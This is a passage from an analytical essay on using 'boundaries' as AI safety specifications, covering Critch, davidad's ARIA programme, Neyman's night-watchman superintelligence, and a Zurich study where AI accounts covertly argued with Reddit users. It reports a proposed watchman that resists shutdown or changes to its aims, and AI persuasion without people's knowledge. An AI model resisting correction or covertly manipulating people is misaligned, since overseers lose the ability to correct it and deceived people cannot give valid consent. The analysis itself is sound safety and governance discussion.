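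Theoretical work hasn't removed the choice either. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) requires that a system and its environment affect each other only through ports, which is almost the same condition as zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. But it defines the ports "at the chosen system boundary and scale". Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) offer a way around the problem of the jailer's habits. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Finding such agents requires considering what would happen if something changed, and the same approach could reveal that the prisoner would stay awake if the jailer left his food alone. But their method works on a chosen set of variables, and Abel and colleagues quote them as saying that the discovery of an agent is relative to that choice.

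### Respect for boundaries as a point of coordination

Critch has another reason for thinking that boundaries are less arbitrary than other values. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't talk to each other can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a town may both go to the main square. Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries stands out in the same way. When many kinds of living systems share a world, he expects standard ways of respecting boundaries to emerge, because ideas such as information and causation are available to all of them, whereas a taste for a particular religion or food isn't. He calls this speculation but says, "I think there's a theorem here."

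Nobody appears to have proved that theorem or tested the conjecture in an experiment. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* supports the conjecture with an informal argument from game theory, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of why people want to feel that they have free will. Critch cites the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects that gives respect for autonomy a central place. But that report came from members of one species in one country, so it is weak evidence about living systems in general. A proper test might simulate many kinds of organisms with different goals and see whether those that respected one another's boundaries did better. The evidence from biology is mixed. Cells in a body cooperate across their membranes, but predators and parasites have long survived by breaking through other creatures'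 boundaries.

Critch's latest version of the idea, in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), doesn't depend on what organisms actually do. He imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question, knowing little beyond the question and the pressures that successful civilisations face. He argues that they would converge on the answer that stealing is bad.

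A reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* replied that whether people call stealing bad depends on how you ask. A civilisation that steals from outsiders might find it odd to group that with stealing from its own members. If you asked about the two separately, its members might agree that stealing from outsiders is good and stealing from each other is bad. "Stealing" also presupposes ownership, so even unanimous agreement that it is bad wouldn't supply a baseline.

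Even a proof of Critch's conjecture might not apply to a guardian. Beings of similar strength have reason to respect one another's boundaries because each can hurt the others if they don't, but a superintelligence with overwhelming power has no such reason. It would respect people's boundaries only if its designers had built it to, and they would first have to specify those boundaries.

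## Davidad's plan to use boundaries as a safety specification

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, wanted to use Critch's boundaries to specify what a real AI must not do. He published the plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI that could end the "acute risk period" without becoming a worse danger itself. This is his term for the years in which somebody might build an AI that kills everyone. The AI he wanted would run for a limited time, perhaps a few decades, while people worked on something better.

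### Checking a plan before anyone uses it

When an AI learns everything in one piece, people can't inspect its beliefs about the world separately from its goals. Davidad wanted to keep the two apart. Experts, helped by AI, would build a world-model, a mathematical description of how the world behaves that people can read and correct. They would separately write down what a plan must achieve and avoid. An AI would then search for a plan and a proof that the plan meets those requirements in the world-model. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that produced it.

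Nobody knows exactly how the world behaves, so davidad proposed using a range of models wide enough to contain one close to reality. A plan has to meet the safety specification in all of them. For example, if experts can't tell whether a new pesticide breaks down in a week or in ten years, a plan to spray it on farmland has to keep people safe either way. One reader of the post explained that this might also stop a scheming AI, because a plan with a hidden harmful effect should look harmful in at least one of the models and so fail.

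Davidad and several colleagues later described the general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where they call the list of requirements a safety specification. They also give a formula for how errors in the world-model add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls to about 69 percent over ten years, even if the proof contains no mistake. With an ε of one in a million, it is 99.6 percent.

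People are especially hard to model, so the paper suggests requiring the plan to be safe for a whole set of things each person might do, rather than predicting what she will do. A plan that was safe only if everybody stayed at home would therefore fail, but one that locked everybody in might pass unless the specification counted confinement as a harm. Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't count it.

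### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The plan depends on someone being able to write the specification. Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can write an understandable list of things that must not happen, such that humanity will almost certainly survive if they hardly ever happen, and that an AI could actually keep them from happening. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions.)

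He gives each item on the list a number that is 0 when nothing is wrong and negative otherwise. If one item counts the people a plan poisons, a plan that poisons ten people scores −10 on that item, even if it also cures a thousand others. Because no plan can score above 0, an AI that has reached 0 on every item has nothing more to gain, whereas an AI told to make people as healthy as possible would never be finished and might end up controlling what everyone eats. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar point, that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely.

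Davidad thought a suitable property, which he called Q, lay somewhere in a very large gap:

All the principles humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

The arrow on the left means that any world that satisfies all those principles also satisfies Q, so Q can't forbid anything in such a world. The arrow on the right means that people survive in any world that satisfies Q. Many different properties might fit between those principles and survival, which makes davidad's task easier than designing a permanent guardian. Humanity will survive whether or not Sturges gets his quiet, so Q can set the limit on noise in the wrong place or leave it out.

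But Q can be too strict or too loose. If it counts every molecule that enters someone's body without permission, no AI can get it to 0 while people still breathe. If it counts only deaths, an AI could get it to 0 by keeping everyone alive and sedated. The hypothesis is that some property avoids both failures, but nobody has produced one yet.

Davidad expected that if one of his hypotheses was false, people would find out before they deployed the AI, so the project would fail without doing harm. That seems right if nobody manages to write Q, but if somebody writes a Q that looks good and has a loophole, the AI could find a valid proof for a terrible plan. To find loopholes, he proposed that some of the AI assistants invent futures that satisfied the current specification but that people would probably hate, so that its writers could fix it.

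### Why he chose boundaries and aimed only at survival

Davidad would have preferred an AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent. He feared that somebody would build a dangerous AI before anybody learned to build a virtuous one, so he proposed a stopgap that needed much less ethics. *Safety first* argues that safety only requires that actively harmful outcomes don't occur, which is hopefully easier than full alignment. Davidad accepted that the stopgap couldn't last, and wrote that without a more ambitious account of what people value, the long-run result would be "astronomical waste".

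Boundaries appealed to davidad because Critch had defined them in terms of causes and information. An AI may reorganise its concepts as it learns, and a rule about dignity might then no longer refer to anything in its world-model. A rule about causes and information is more likely to keep its meaning. In a comment that appears in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his favourite target for an AI, "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

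In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad says he wants to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. An AI might predict a person so well that it treats her as part of its environment. Davidad suggests that boundaries could pick out the humans in the AI's world-model, so that it would have to treat them as players who make choices.

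### Preventing violations or only not committing them

At first, while the AI was building infrastructure on a planetary scale, davidad would have scored only the AI's own effect on the listed harms. The AI would be forbidden to stab anyone, but it would have no duty to stop people from stabbing each other. If the score later included harms caused by anyone, the AI would take on that duty and so become a guardian.

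On Twitter, davidad described a guardian of this kind, a "night watchman" that would give its citizens, possibly including AIs, basic security and do nothing else. In his proposal, it would judge the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of her boundary and any shortfall in her access to natural resources. This rule prevents the guardian from sacrificing one person to make a million others slightly safer. But if one person is being tortured and the guardian can't stop it, the score stays the same even if a thousand others are tortured just as badly. A designer could fix this by having the guardian compare the next worst-off citizens whenever two outcomes tie.

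A guardian with a duty to prevent boundary violations may have to commit some. A reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would call ethical although it violates his boundary. The compiler then considered a rule to minimise total violations, but complained that it came very close to utilitarianism. A guardian following this rule would shoot a gunman to save five people, but it would also hand an innocent man to a mob that would otherwise kill five. Under ordinary ideas of self-defence, these cases differ in who the aggressor is. The aggressor is easy to identify in the invasion of Poland, but identifying one requires a baseline when two communities claim the same harbour.

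### Cancer, clean water and standards of living

A tumour grows from a person's own cells, so it can kill her without anything crossing her boundary. According to an explanation of davidad's plan quoted in the same compilation, the AI probably couldn't have the job of preventing deaths from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary and fighting it "would conflict with boundary preservation". It could still protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

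That division is not entirely clean. A virus that spreads between people causes most cervical cancer, and asbestos fibres from a factory can cause a tumour decades after someone breathes them in. The virus or fibres crossed the boundary long before the disease appeared, so an AI that protected boundaries would have had to act then. Pandemics don't fit neatly either, because a cold crosses the same boundary as a deadly flu, in the same way. The AI would have to tell them apart by how much damage they do, which requires a threshold like the ones for noise and exhaust.

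Davidad's original purpose was to ensure humanity's survival, and a specification can do that while ignoring cancer, which kills a great many people but won't end humanity. Cancer becomes a serious objection only if someone wants the same short list to govern the world permanently.

Davidad agreed that boundaries don't obviously cover clean air and water, and that a specification would also need "a tractably small set of other desiderata". Poisoning a river crosses nobody's boundary until somebody drinks from it, and diverting the river can make the people downstream die of thirst without anything ever crossing their boundaries.

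A reader of the compilation imagined a larger version of this, in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. Everyone starves, though the AI hasn't touched anybody. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But an AI that took over by being cheaper than every farmer, without promising anything, would have taken nothing from anyone under this rule.

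Davidad's own answer was to supplement the list of bad things with a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to have at least their previous standard of living. This would rule out an AI that lets people starve, but it would guarantee far more to someone who owns a yacht than to someone who sleeps in a doorway. Protecting whatever people have when the rule takes effect is a substantial political choice to make inside a safety specification. A fixed minimum for everyone would be a different choice, and somebody would have to set the amount.

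### The surgeon and the missing protocol

A surgeon who removes the tumour raises the opposite problem, because she does cross the boundary. Davidad himself points out that if an AI protected people's skin from blades and couldn't recognise permission, the patient couldn't stop an "overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking the operation. A world that lived up to humanity's principles would have surgeons, so a rule against every cut can't be the Q he was looking for.

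Davidad wanted a boundary protocol, a procedure by which people could open their boundaries to one another and the AI could recognise when they had. He credited the idea to Critch and thought that, if it worked, it would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries. But he said he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics, and he hoped Critch could do so with help from workshops that researchers were organising in 2024. Under Critch's published definition, a system opens its boundary by acting according to its own decision rule, but this doesn't distinguish a consenting patient from a robbery victim.

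Computer security offers a partial model. The compilation lists the work of Mark Miller, who studies systems in which a program can read or change something only if it has permission. A boundary protocol might let a patient give a surgeon permission to cut for one operation on one day. The patient could withdraw that permission until the anaesthetic took effect.

Once a patient is under anaesthetic, she can't withdraw her permission, and the surgeon may find a second tumour. The protocol needs a rule for whether her permission covers removing it. It also needs a rule for a man who arrives unconscious after a car crash. If only he can consent to crossing his boundary, the AI will stop the doctors from treating him while he bleeds to death. If his wife can consent for him, the protocol has to define who can consent for someone else and when. Hospitals have workable rules for all this, but those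 rules depend on views about families, what most patients would want and when a life is worth saving.

Permissions also would not solve the problem of the robbery victim, because a computer will accept a password from a user who is being held at gunpoint.

### Unborn children, assisted dying and small doses

A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked when a fetus or a baby gets its own boundary. If a fetus has none, a doctor who performs an abortion crosses only the woman's boundary, with her permission. If it has one, the doctor violates the fetus's boundary. An AI that only had to avoid committing violations could avoid the question by performing no abortions, but a guardian would have to restrain the doctor or let the abortion proceed, and either choice assumes an answer.

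The same reader asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary exists to keep a body alive. Critch requires a living system to have a decision process that keeps it going, so a system that opens its boundary in order to end is an odd case. One could argue that the patient's consent makes the injection permissible, as it does for a surgeon's cut, or that a protocol exists to serve the living system and so can't authorise its destruction. Catholics and advocates of assisted dying have nearly the same disagreement, and the mathematics doesn't resolve it.

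The reader's last question, how much of a toxin you can give someone before it becomes a violation, raises the threshold problem again. The reader couldn't think of one rule that would cover the carbon dioxide in a person's breath, a little alcohol, and a lot of alcohol.

To solve this problem, the reader suggested that some boundaries are a matter of preference, and that designers could copy the ones the law already protects. This would be easier to deploy than a new theory of boundaries, and it would tell the AI how to treat most fetuses and most glasses of wine. But abortion and euthanasia are legal in some countries and crimes in others, so the AI would protect different beings in different countries. It would also give no protection to people whom the law itself harms, as it harmed slaves.

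### What happened to the plan at ARIA

Davidad got public money to develop his approach when ARIA, the British research agency, made him director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which now has £59 million in backing. In 2024 he added a note to his original post saying that the programme's thesis had largely replaced it.

In that thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, kept the world-model, the specification and the proof, and called the result a "gatekeeper". But the example of a specification that he gave contains no boundaries. It requires that

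P(someone is harmed with the AI, and would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The formula doesn't define "harmed," but it has a clear baseline, which is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. By that baseline, an AI that ignores the cancer patient hasn't harmed her, as in davidad's earlier plan. But if her cancer counts as harm, she would have been harmed anyway, so the AI could injure her without raising the probability that she is harmed. Counting each injury separately could fix this, but it would require a list of what counts as an injury.

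*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* admits that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. It also warns against substitutes that are easier to measure, because a powerful AI can satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. Boundaries could be such a substitute. In ordinary life, people harmed by others have usually had their boundaries crossed, but an AI searching through millions of plans could find ways to cause harm without crossing any, as in the examples of the locked gate and the economy that stops.

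The programme never tested this. Its planned demonstrations were tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, and an AI can keep a grid stable without a definition of a person's boundaries. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of those abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped the next round of grid and supply-chain projects in favour of cybersecurity. Davidad became a technical advisor, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director.

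In the new *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, now builds tools that let AI agents prove that software and hardware work correctly. By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

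Neither version of the thesis contains a boundary specification, and nobody appears to have published one or tested one on an AI. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress as its reason for the changes, not any discovery about boundaries, so the deontic sufficiency hypothesis remains untested.

One of davidad's later ideas does involve something Critch counts as a boundary, a firewall. In the 2025 interview, davidad said the leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works, which would protect connections between infrastructure such as power stations and water systems. A firewall's boundary is far easier to specify than a person's, because an administrator has already decided which computers are inside and what traffic may come through. The proof only has to show that the software carries out those decisions.

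### Boundaries as one value among several

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats boundaries as a large part of ethics, but not all of it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he contrasts ordinary human decency with Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He asks what we would think of friendly, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors and Mormons. He calls wanting to stop them a meddling preference, like the prude's wish about what the lewd man reads.

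So far this is close to davidad's view, but Carlsmith's boundaries allow more exceptions. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn, and a massacre can justify crossing a national border. He notes that people usually justify such crossings by pointing to another violation inside the boundary, so a guardian that protected individuals could accept many of these crossings. He also thinks decent people give other people's wishes some intrinsic weight. Besides refraining from killing strangers, they help them, on the strangers' own terms, when they can do so easily.

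He is also less hopeful than Critch that this ethic is natural enough for many kinds of agents to converge on it, and he denies that it is a fully "neutral arbiter". Deciding when something becomes somebody's, or whether to tax rich paperclip lovers for the benefit of poor staple lovers, probably requires specifically human values. If he's right, a designer can still use boundaries, but can't derive them from mathematics first and add the values afterwards.

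The two views differ most over what a guardian should do for people whom nobody is attacking. Suppose a boy has leukaemia and the guardian knows a cure. A ban on unconsented crossings allows the guardian to offer the cure, which most parents would accept, but doesn't require the offer, so a guardian that only enforces the ban will let him die. That might be acceptable for the sake of safety in a stopgap that lasts a few years, but it is much harder to defend in a guardian that rules for centuries.

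Defenders of a minimal rule can reply that people agree more about attacks than about help. Hardly anyone wants to be poisoned, but some deaf parents don't want a doctor to give their child hearing, and a guardian charged with improving lives would have to take a side. A short list of rules also leaves less room for an irreversible mistake. Help could also come from other AIs. Davidad expected that everyone could safely have their own AI once a night watchman was in place, so the boy's doctor might have one that could provide the cure.

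The points about mistakes and other sources of help are good, though the second holds only if the boy's family can afford that help. The claim about agreement is weaker. People do agree that violations are wrong, but partly because the word leaves open what counts as one. The dispute over abortion, for example, is largely about where a boundary lies. "Give the cure to anyone who asks for it" is also a short rule, and more people would probably support it than any definition of who owns a river. It crosses nobody's boundary without consent, and following it might take a superintelligence very little effort. Davidad had already gone beyond boundaries when he added clean water and a minimum standard of living.

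Offering treatment to anyone who asks also respects the deaf couple's wishes about their own ears, since nobody has to accept. It works less well for the boy, who is too young to ask. If his parents are Jehovah's Witnesses and the treatment needs a blood transfusion, they may refuse it for him, and the guardian must decide whether their refusal protects his boundary or only theirs.

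## Neyman's superintelligence that protects states from one another

Davidad's night watchman would protect individual citizens. In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposed one with almost the same name that would mainly protect states. He wrote *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* after a week's visit to Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and learned only afterwards of davidad's idea. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

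Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence, that researchers have basically learned to make one do what they intend, and that war looks possible. The two countries might then agree to build a single superintelligence to keep the peace. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still handle ordinary murders. The major powers could, by consensus, change the superintelligence's duties or retire it.

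### The watchman's duties

A ban on interference between states would require the superintelligence to stop invasions, once somebody has settled where the borders are, and to stop a terrorist from releasing a virus that will spread abroad. Neyman also wants it to prevent genocide, but a government can murder its own citizens without crossing any border. A duty to prevent genocide follows only if people have boundaries of their own, at least against mass killing. The superintelligence then needs a threshold between one murder and a genocide, and a government that killed its dissidents a few at a time might stay below it for years.

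Two further duties protect the watchman's ability to carry out the others. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by agreed procedures, and it would stop or audit any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence. A laboratory that trains a model hasn't yet harmed anyone, so the watchman would be crossing a state's boundary to prevent a risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that suggests how far inside a country such enforcement might reach. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, check what their owners did with them and ban dangerous research. As with Nozick's trains, someone has to decide how much risk is too much, though this decision doesn't require ranking ways of life.

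A ban on interference doesn't cover the watchman's remaining duties. The watchman would block premature claims to space, where there is nobody to interfere with. It would forbid underhanded bargaining, so it would need a standard for fair bargaining. It would also prevent lock-in, meaning arrangements that later generations can't undo, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI. A dictator who uses AI to stay in power may leave his neighbours in peace, so the watchman could act against him only if its rules limited how rulers may govern. One commenter called such additions poison pills, because most negotiators use some leverage and powerful countries would be reluctant to give it up. Others worried about the surveillance the watchman would need and about whether anyone could trust it with so much power.

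### Taiwan and the choice of borders

Neyman thinks the treaty might need an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because China might not sign without one. He would find this sad but perhaps necessary.

Even without an exception, the superintelligence would have no clear way to handle Taiwan, which has its own army, elections and passports but which most governments don't formally recognise as a state. A Chinese landing would be an invasion if Taiwan is a state, but an internal matter if it is part of China, in which case an American fleet that blocked the landing would be interfering. One commenter asked what would happen if China sent police to make arrests instead of sending soldiers.

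A designer could have the watchman protect whoever governs each territory on the day it starts work. This would protect Taiwan without a ruling on its history, but it would also protect a conqueror who had taken territory the week before. If governments knew the date in advance, they would have a reason to seize land before then. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply to a 2026 plan for slowing down AI, warns of the same incentive with wealth, since people who expect their holdings to become permanent will grab as much as possible first.

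Protecting only the states that other governments recognise would remove that incentive but leave Taiwan unprotected. The watchman could also let the inhabitants vote, and they would probably choose protection. Tibetans and Catalans might then want a vote too, and someone would have to decide who could take part. China could say that all of China should vote on Taiwan.

Writing an exception into the treaty would let bargaining power settle the matter. Neyman compares the negotiations to those over the US Constitution, whose framers compromised on the slave trade because a union was so clearly in the states' interest. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because the enslaved people harmed by that compromise had no delegates, and the Taiwanese might have none either. *Freeing Thucydides*, which argues that AI enforcers could let rival states give up their weapons, concedes that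 the balance of power at the time of the deal would decide what everyone got. If the AIs were personally loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everybody else.

### People inside the borders

Neyman's list of the superintelligence's duties does not include protecting a right to leave a state. If the superintelligence had started work in 1961, as East Germany was building the Berlin Wall, it would have left the wall alone. The wall stood on the eastern side of the border, the guards mostly shot at East Germans, and no state had invaded another. When West Berliners dug tunnels to get people out, East Germany could have complained that the diggers were the ones crossing a boundary.

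A right to leave can matter even to people who stay. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a greedy superintelligence would treat people better if they could flee to a rival than if they were trapped. Alexander made a similar argument about human communities. A watchman that protected all governments from foreign armies and let them lock their people in would remove two of the main reasons governments have to treat their people well.

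If the watchman protected individuals rather than states, it would have to open the wall, and presumably free political prisoners and stop torture. Governments already argue about a smaller version of this. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without the approval of the UN Security Council. Defenders of humanitarian intervention hold that a government that massacres its citizens loses its claim to be left alone. Opponents reply that strong states use rescue as a pretext, that bombs kill the people they are supposed to save, and that a people should win its own freedom. A watchman that could disarm a government without injuring anyone would answer the objection about bombs, and if it had no interests of its own, it might also answer the one about pretexts. It couldn't answer the objection that a people should win its own freedom, because that depends on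 whether the boundary belongs to a people or to each person.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls asked what principles the representatives of peoples would accept. One was a duty not to intervene in one another's affairs, except in response to grave violations of a short list of human rights. Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought he should have started with individuals. Rawls accepted that borders are historically arbitrary but argued that somebody has to be responsible for each territory. He also required even non-liberal societies to let people emigrate and to help them do so.

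Neyman could add a right to leave without making the watchman responsible for every prison. The watchman would still have to force some borders open, which would make rulers who depend on closed borders less likely to sign. An emigrant also needs another state to admit her, and a watchman that protects states would have no reason to require any state to do so. One commenter suggested separate watchmen for separate jurisdictions, with free movement so that people could choose between them. That would give people a way out, but if one watchman closed its border, a higher authority would have to open it.

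Protection against genocide raises the question of borders again. Another commenter imagined a state that begins to exterminate a regional minority, and the minority then tries to secede. The superintelligence could stop the killing and leave the border unchanged, but the survivors would still be ruled by the government that had tried to kill them. If it let them secede, it would need a rule for how badly a state must behave before losing territory.

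Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes much the same for star systems as Neyman does for states. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligence to protect property rights and stop settlers from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the settlers could govern themselves however they wished. These rules include no right to leave, and a tyrant with only a few thousand victims would presumably not break them.

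The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, goes further in protecting individuals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's supplement on space would rule out torture and slavery, but a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its caveat that finding the exact limits might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". So even a very short list of protections for individuals needs someone to interpret it.

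### A threat to publish drawings

In Neyman's example of underhanded bargaining, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless a group of Muslim countries signs a treaty. Drawing them is legal in the United States, and pictures that stay there don't enter any other country's territory. As with the boatman and the swimmer, the United States threatens only to do something it is already allowed to do.

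The threat still affects what a signature means. Normally a signature is evidence that a country expects to be better off with the treaty than without it. But suppose the Muslim countries would lose 5 from the treaty and 8 from the drawings. They would sign, though they would have refused without the threat, so their signature shows only that they prefer the treaty to the drawings.

The watchman could forbid the drawings themselves, but it would then be enforcing a religious rule in America. A more neutral test is to consider what the United States would have done with no chance to bargain. The government would then have had no reason to draw Muhammad, so it would be making the drawings only to hurt the other side. The watchman could forbid the threat on that ground without ruling on blasphemy. A tariff that protects steelworkers passes this test because the government would want it even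 if it could not bargain.

The test also catches threats that many people approve of. Economic sanctions against a government that tortures prisoners also cost the countries that impose them, and those countries often impose them only to make the torture stop. A designer could exempt sanctions on the ground that nobody is obliged to trade. But then a country that controls a landlocked neighbour's only road to the sea could threaten to close it, and the watchman could not call that extortion without a baseline for whether the neighbour has a right to use the road.

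In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that threats endanger trade between groups with different values. People who hold something sacred are especially vulnerable, since an outsider who doesn't share their belief can threaten it while giving up almost nothing. A superintelligence that ignored such threats would leave them at a disadvantage in every negotiation, though a neutral rule may affect groups unequally.

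### Selling a galaxy

Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers its parts of Canada and gets the Milky Way except the Earth. He thinks we should now regard the treaty as illegitimate, because those powers didn't speak for current and future people and didn't realise how much they were giving up. For the same reasons, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe today and sent probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes.

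Suppose a poor state sells its claim to a galaxy for debt relief. The watchman could better inform the state by telling it how much energy the galaxy contains. But the value of that energy depends on what people want to do with it. A state whose citizens want to stay on Earth and live as their grandparents did might hear all the facts and still prefer to be free of debt. The only remaining objection would be that its government can't speak for people who aren't born yet, some of whom may want the galaxy.

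That objection also applies to a lot of land on Earth. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, long before anyone knew how much oil was there, and neither government asked the people who lived there. By Neyman's reasoning the sale looks illegitimate, yet his superintelligence would defend Alaska against a Russian landing. He could answer that people have built their lives in Alaska on the assumption that the border will stay where it is, whereas nobody lives in a distant galaxy, so little is lost by waiting. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it rests on the harm of upsetting existing arrangements, not on whether anyone validly consented to them.

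Waiting is also bad for people who want to go now. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who sees outer space as "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". If settlers on a probe want to leave every state and take nothing that belongs to anyone else, turning them back denies them an exit.

One commenter thought Neyman's rule was unnecessary because everyone would by now ignore a treaty that gave England the galaxy. The commenter's example was the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world between Spain and Portugal and was almost completely ignored by everyone else. *Carving up the future* treats the same treaty as a warning. The two countries finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps of what they were dividing, and Brazilians speak Portuguese as a result. Tordesillas lost much of its force because other European powers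 could take land it denied them. They could not do that under a watchman that enforced treaties and banned conquest, so a foolish claim would be more dangerous than it was in 1494.

Giving the claims to individuals would keep governments from selling them, but the individuals might sell them instead. In the epilogue to *AI 2040: Plan A*, some people buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this with post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply. It proposes banning such sales, while the plan's supplement suggests a waiting period. A waiting period helps if sellers use it to learn what they own, but it might not protect them from the advanced AI described in *On Owning Galaxies*, which finds a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. A ban would stop that AI,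 but it would also prevent well-informed people from trading their claims for a comfortable life on Earth.

### What replaces war as the last resort

Countries negotiate today knowing that if talks fail, one of them might go to war. A commenter on Neyman's proposal pointed out that if the watchman bans war, a great deal depends on what happens instead when talks fail. On Earth, everyone could keep the property they have, but that doesn't work for resources that nobody owns yet.

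Suppose two blocs could get 100 from a region of space by developing it together, and that each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds.

| If they fail to agree | Bloc A would get | Bloc B would get | Split if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes what it can reach first | 50 | 10 | 70 to 30 |
| Nobody may touch the region | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |

The watchman never takes sides in the negotiation, but whoever writes the rule for what happens if talks fail shifts 20 from one bloc to the other. A "first come, first served" rule might heavily favour the United States. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space.

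The commenter saw that this is a problem for Neyman's hope of leaving big questions until people are wiser. A country that expects to do worse under the watchman than without it may refuse to sign, so the treaty might have to settle part of the division of space at the start. Neyman suggests the watchman could resolve unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power. If that includes military power, countries will still get roughly what they could have won by fighting.

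A similar dispute concerns the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the American and Chinese presidents argue over a risky kind of AI research and "bargain and threaten" until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to limit what they can threaten each other over. A reply on behalf of the plan's authors says that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and think even the loose version improves on the present situation. That may be true of a plan to slow AI research, but a guardian with overwhelming power can't leave its procedure so open, because it has to know which side to restrain when the talks fail.

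Countries that can't fight may also try to win by persuasion. Another commenter worried that an American or Chinese superintelligence could try to disrupt the other country's culture. The commenter thought the watchman could prevent this, but that legitimate influence is harder to define than an invasion, and a slightly wrong definition might become permanent. The choice of unit, state or citizen, matters here too. If the state controls the boundary, its government decides what gets in, like the monarch in Archipelago. If each citizen controls it, anyone who chooses to listen to a foreign broadcast has let it in, and a bloc could take over a country by persuading its voters to join. Neyman would let countries unite as long as nobody coerced them, so the watchman would have to distinguish a union voters had freely chosen from one a superintelligence had talked them into.

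## AI persuasion and the validity of consent

A superintelligence that could persuade a country's voters to accept a union could also persuade one woman to stay in a sect she had meant to leave. A guardian would have to decide whether her agreement was valid even if nobody had threatened her, because agreement obtained by manipulation doesn't count as consent. Researchers have already tested a much weaker AI persuader on people who didn't know about it, and it is hard to say whose boundary the researchers crossed.

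### An unannounced experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post opinions and invite strangers to argue against them. If a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to join these arguments without telling anyone. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

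According to the team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 draft replies to each post. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and an AI account posted the winner. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote the replies.

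| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI without a profile | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

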